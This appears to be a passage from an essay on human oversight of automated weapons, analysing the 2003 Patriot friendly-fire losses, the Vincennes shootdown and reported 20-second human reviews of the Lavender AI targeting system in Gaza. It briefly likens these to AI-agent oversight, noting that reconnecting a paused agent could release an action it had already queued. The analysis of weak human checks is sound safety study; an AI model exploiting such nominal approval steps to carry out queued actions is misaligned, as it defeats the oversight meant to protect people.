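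The British board found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board also criticised the rules of engagement and the routes planned for returning aircraft.

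Consulting headquarters over the relay would probably have taken too long, as McCarthy argues in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013). But headquarters could have used the same relay before any emergency to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria.

Missing information was the main cause, since an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. A faster decision would only have destroyed the aircraft sooner. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would probably have saved it.

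It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The board put the decision time at about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) put it at less than ten seconds. The two sources may have counted from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and its classification as a missile, but neither explains its figure.

If the board is right, the crew could have waited a little before firing. Suppose that losing the battery is five times as bad as losing the aircraft, and that watching the track for half a minute always reveals a friendly aircraft but lowers the chance of stopping a real missile from 90 to 70 per cent. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance that the track is a real missile is below 50 per cent, but a crew with only ten seconds in total cannot wait that long.

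### The order that fired at the F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and tracking the same aircraft. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order caused an interceptor to launch. Its seeker found no missile where the computer had predicted one, but detected the F/A-18.

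The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different finding by US Central Command, that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and each report increased confidence in the others. If interference between the radars caused the false track, the reports were not independent, so their agreement added little evidence, like a vote among reactor sensors with the same fault.

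If Hawley is right, the extra human step failed because the person taking it did not know, or forgot, what the order would do in that mode. The commanders had added an approval but no new evidence about the track. An AI company could make a similar mistake if an engineer reconnected a paused agent to inspect it and so released an action the agent had already queued.

### Trust in a system that was usually right

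The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in the 30 days of the campaign with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier would be wrong in a large share of its missile reports. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about 13 missiles, four of which would be friendly aircraft.

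Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks. The task force found that they suited this war poorly, and recommended giving operators more control. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed such a well-known problem. Batteries also often lacked good links to the rest of the air defence system, the task force found.

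More human control would have required more experienced and better-trained crews. Hawley found that the Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them mainly in routines. In Patriot's culture, crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Operational tests had exposed classification errors, but the developers had not fully corrected them and the Army had not covered them in training. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to give to crews with so little training.

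The job also involved long periods when nothing happened. After the losses, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this, because people are poor at monitoring a system when they rarely have to intervene.

*Machine Failing* argues that operators with more experience would still have had too little time and information to reduce the risk much. This is persuasive for the Tornado, whose IFF was silent, but less so for the F/A-18, because a director who understood automatic mode might have held back the order.

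An earlier case shows that operators may fire on the wrong target even with accurate data and several minutes to decide. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* records that the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Operators had no display of how fast the altitude was changing, so they had to compare readings taken at different times, and some did this in their heads. An engineer who had used similar systems in combat had argued for such a display in the 1970s, without success.

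### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can give permission, and writes that it effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the rule was never tested. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

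The Army also developed a coordination centre at battalion level, with a wider view of the air battle than two people in a cabin could have. Developers had to show that it improved decisions and did so fast enough. Hawley reported that conditions that could lead to friendly fire were still "all-too-frequent" during a 2006 test of the new arrangement and upgraded software. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added situations like those of 2003 to their training, but did not lengthen the training much.

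Britain concentrated on identifying aircraft. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification friend or foe (IFF) system with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Either measure would have alerted the Patriot crew or the pilots to the IFF failure without slowing anyone down.

More human decision time was therefore part of the remedy, but nobody could give a crew more time once a missile was in flight. The Air Force rule added a second decision-maker, which risked firing too late. The other changes were mostly meant to help crews use the available time better.

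In a later friendly-fire incident, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea, according to Janes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some systemic.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

A Patriot crew has to hurry because something may be about to hit it. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, reviewers hurried through lists of people a computer had marked as possible bombing targets.

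*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described an AI system called Lavender, which marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One source quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had chosen the person.

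The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the Israeli military confirmed its intelligence officers use AI, but said the output is only advisory and people make the key targeting decisions. The use of AI and the existence of a human approval step are therefore not in dispute. The 20-second reviews, the 37,000 names and a 10 per cent error rate are allegations that rest on the magazine's reporting from anonymous sources. The accounts don't establish how many of the marked people the army bombed, or how typical the 20-second review was.

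If the allegations are accurate, the review could have removed few of the errors. Suppose 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and ten of those are women. Checking only that each person is male would remove those ten and leave 90 errors among 990 names, so the error rate would fall from 10 to about 9 per cent. A careful reviewer would do no better with the same check. People can judge some things in seconds, as the experiments on permission prompts showed, but they cannot judge whether intelligence supports a killing without reading it.

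Unlike in the Patriot losses, the time limit here was largely a choice. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes one person about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about nine working weeks for a team of 50. An army might lack that many trained analysts, and information about where someone is can quickly go out of date. But another reported system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The military did not have to wait for that alert to check whether someone belonged on the list.

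By the counterfactual tests used for the other cases, decision latency was not the problem in these reviews, because approving a name in one second instead of 20 would not have improved the decision. Some of the missing information was in intelligence files that reviewers were not required to open. A longer review would have helped only if officers had used the extra time to read those files and had been free to reject a name.

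### Whether a person is too slow

The case for automatic fire is strongest when many missiles arrive together. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only six. Hawley has long warned about Patriot's automatic mode, but accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause harm by holding it back.

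Some military writers extend the argument to choosing targets in general. A 2021 book by an Israeli officer, whom Abraham identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets (the phrase appears in Progressive Hub's copy of the article). But speed in air defence protects people from a missile already on its way, and that reason does not apply to a list of people to target. Approving more targets per day may be a military advantage, but it is a weaker reason to accept errors.

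One reply to the argument from speed is to allow automatic fire only against certain kinds of target, in certain places and for limited periods. A commander could permit it against ballistic missiles during an attack but exclude the corridors friendly aircraft use to return. Criteria limited to Iraq's known weapons might well have saved the Tornado. However, such limits depend on correct classification. A limit to ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Patriot's automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, which made fine limits difficult. The action envelope proposed for software security would rule out automatic fire altogether, because it covers only actions an organisation can reverse.

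The alternative is to act more slowly and accept that some attacks will get through, which the Air Force in effect chose in April 2003. This is reasonable when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, but dangerous for a city under bombardment. Slower approval is far less risky for targets that pose no immediate threat.

US policy allows both approaches. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. It exempts some supervised systems from an extra senior review if they defend bases or ships against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. It also requires weapons to keep an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If a weapon cannot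 do so, it must end the engagement or seek further instructions from an operator.

The wording leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. Hawley observed that an older requirement for "positive human control" had never been clearly defined and had little effect on air defence, where developers could meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A stricter rule could specify the evidence a person must examine before approving a target, such as the intelligence behind a name on a list, and set a minimum time for examining it when no attack is under way.
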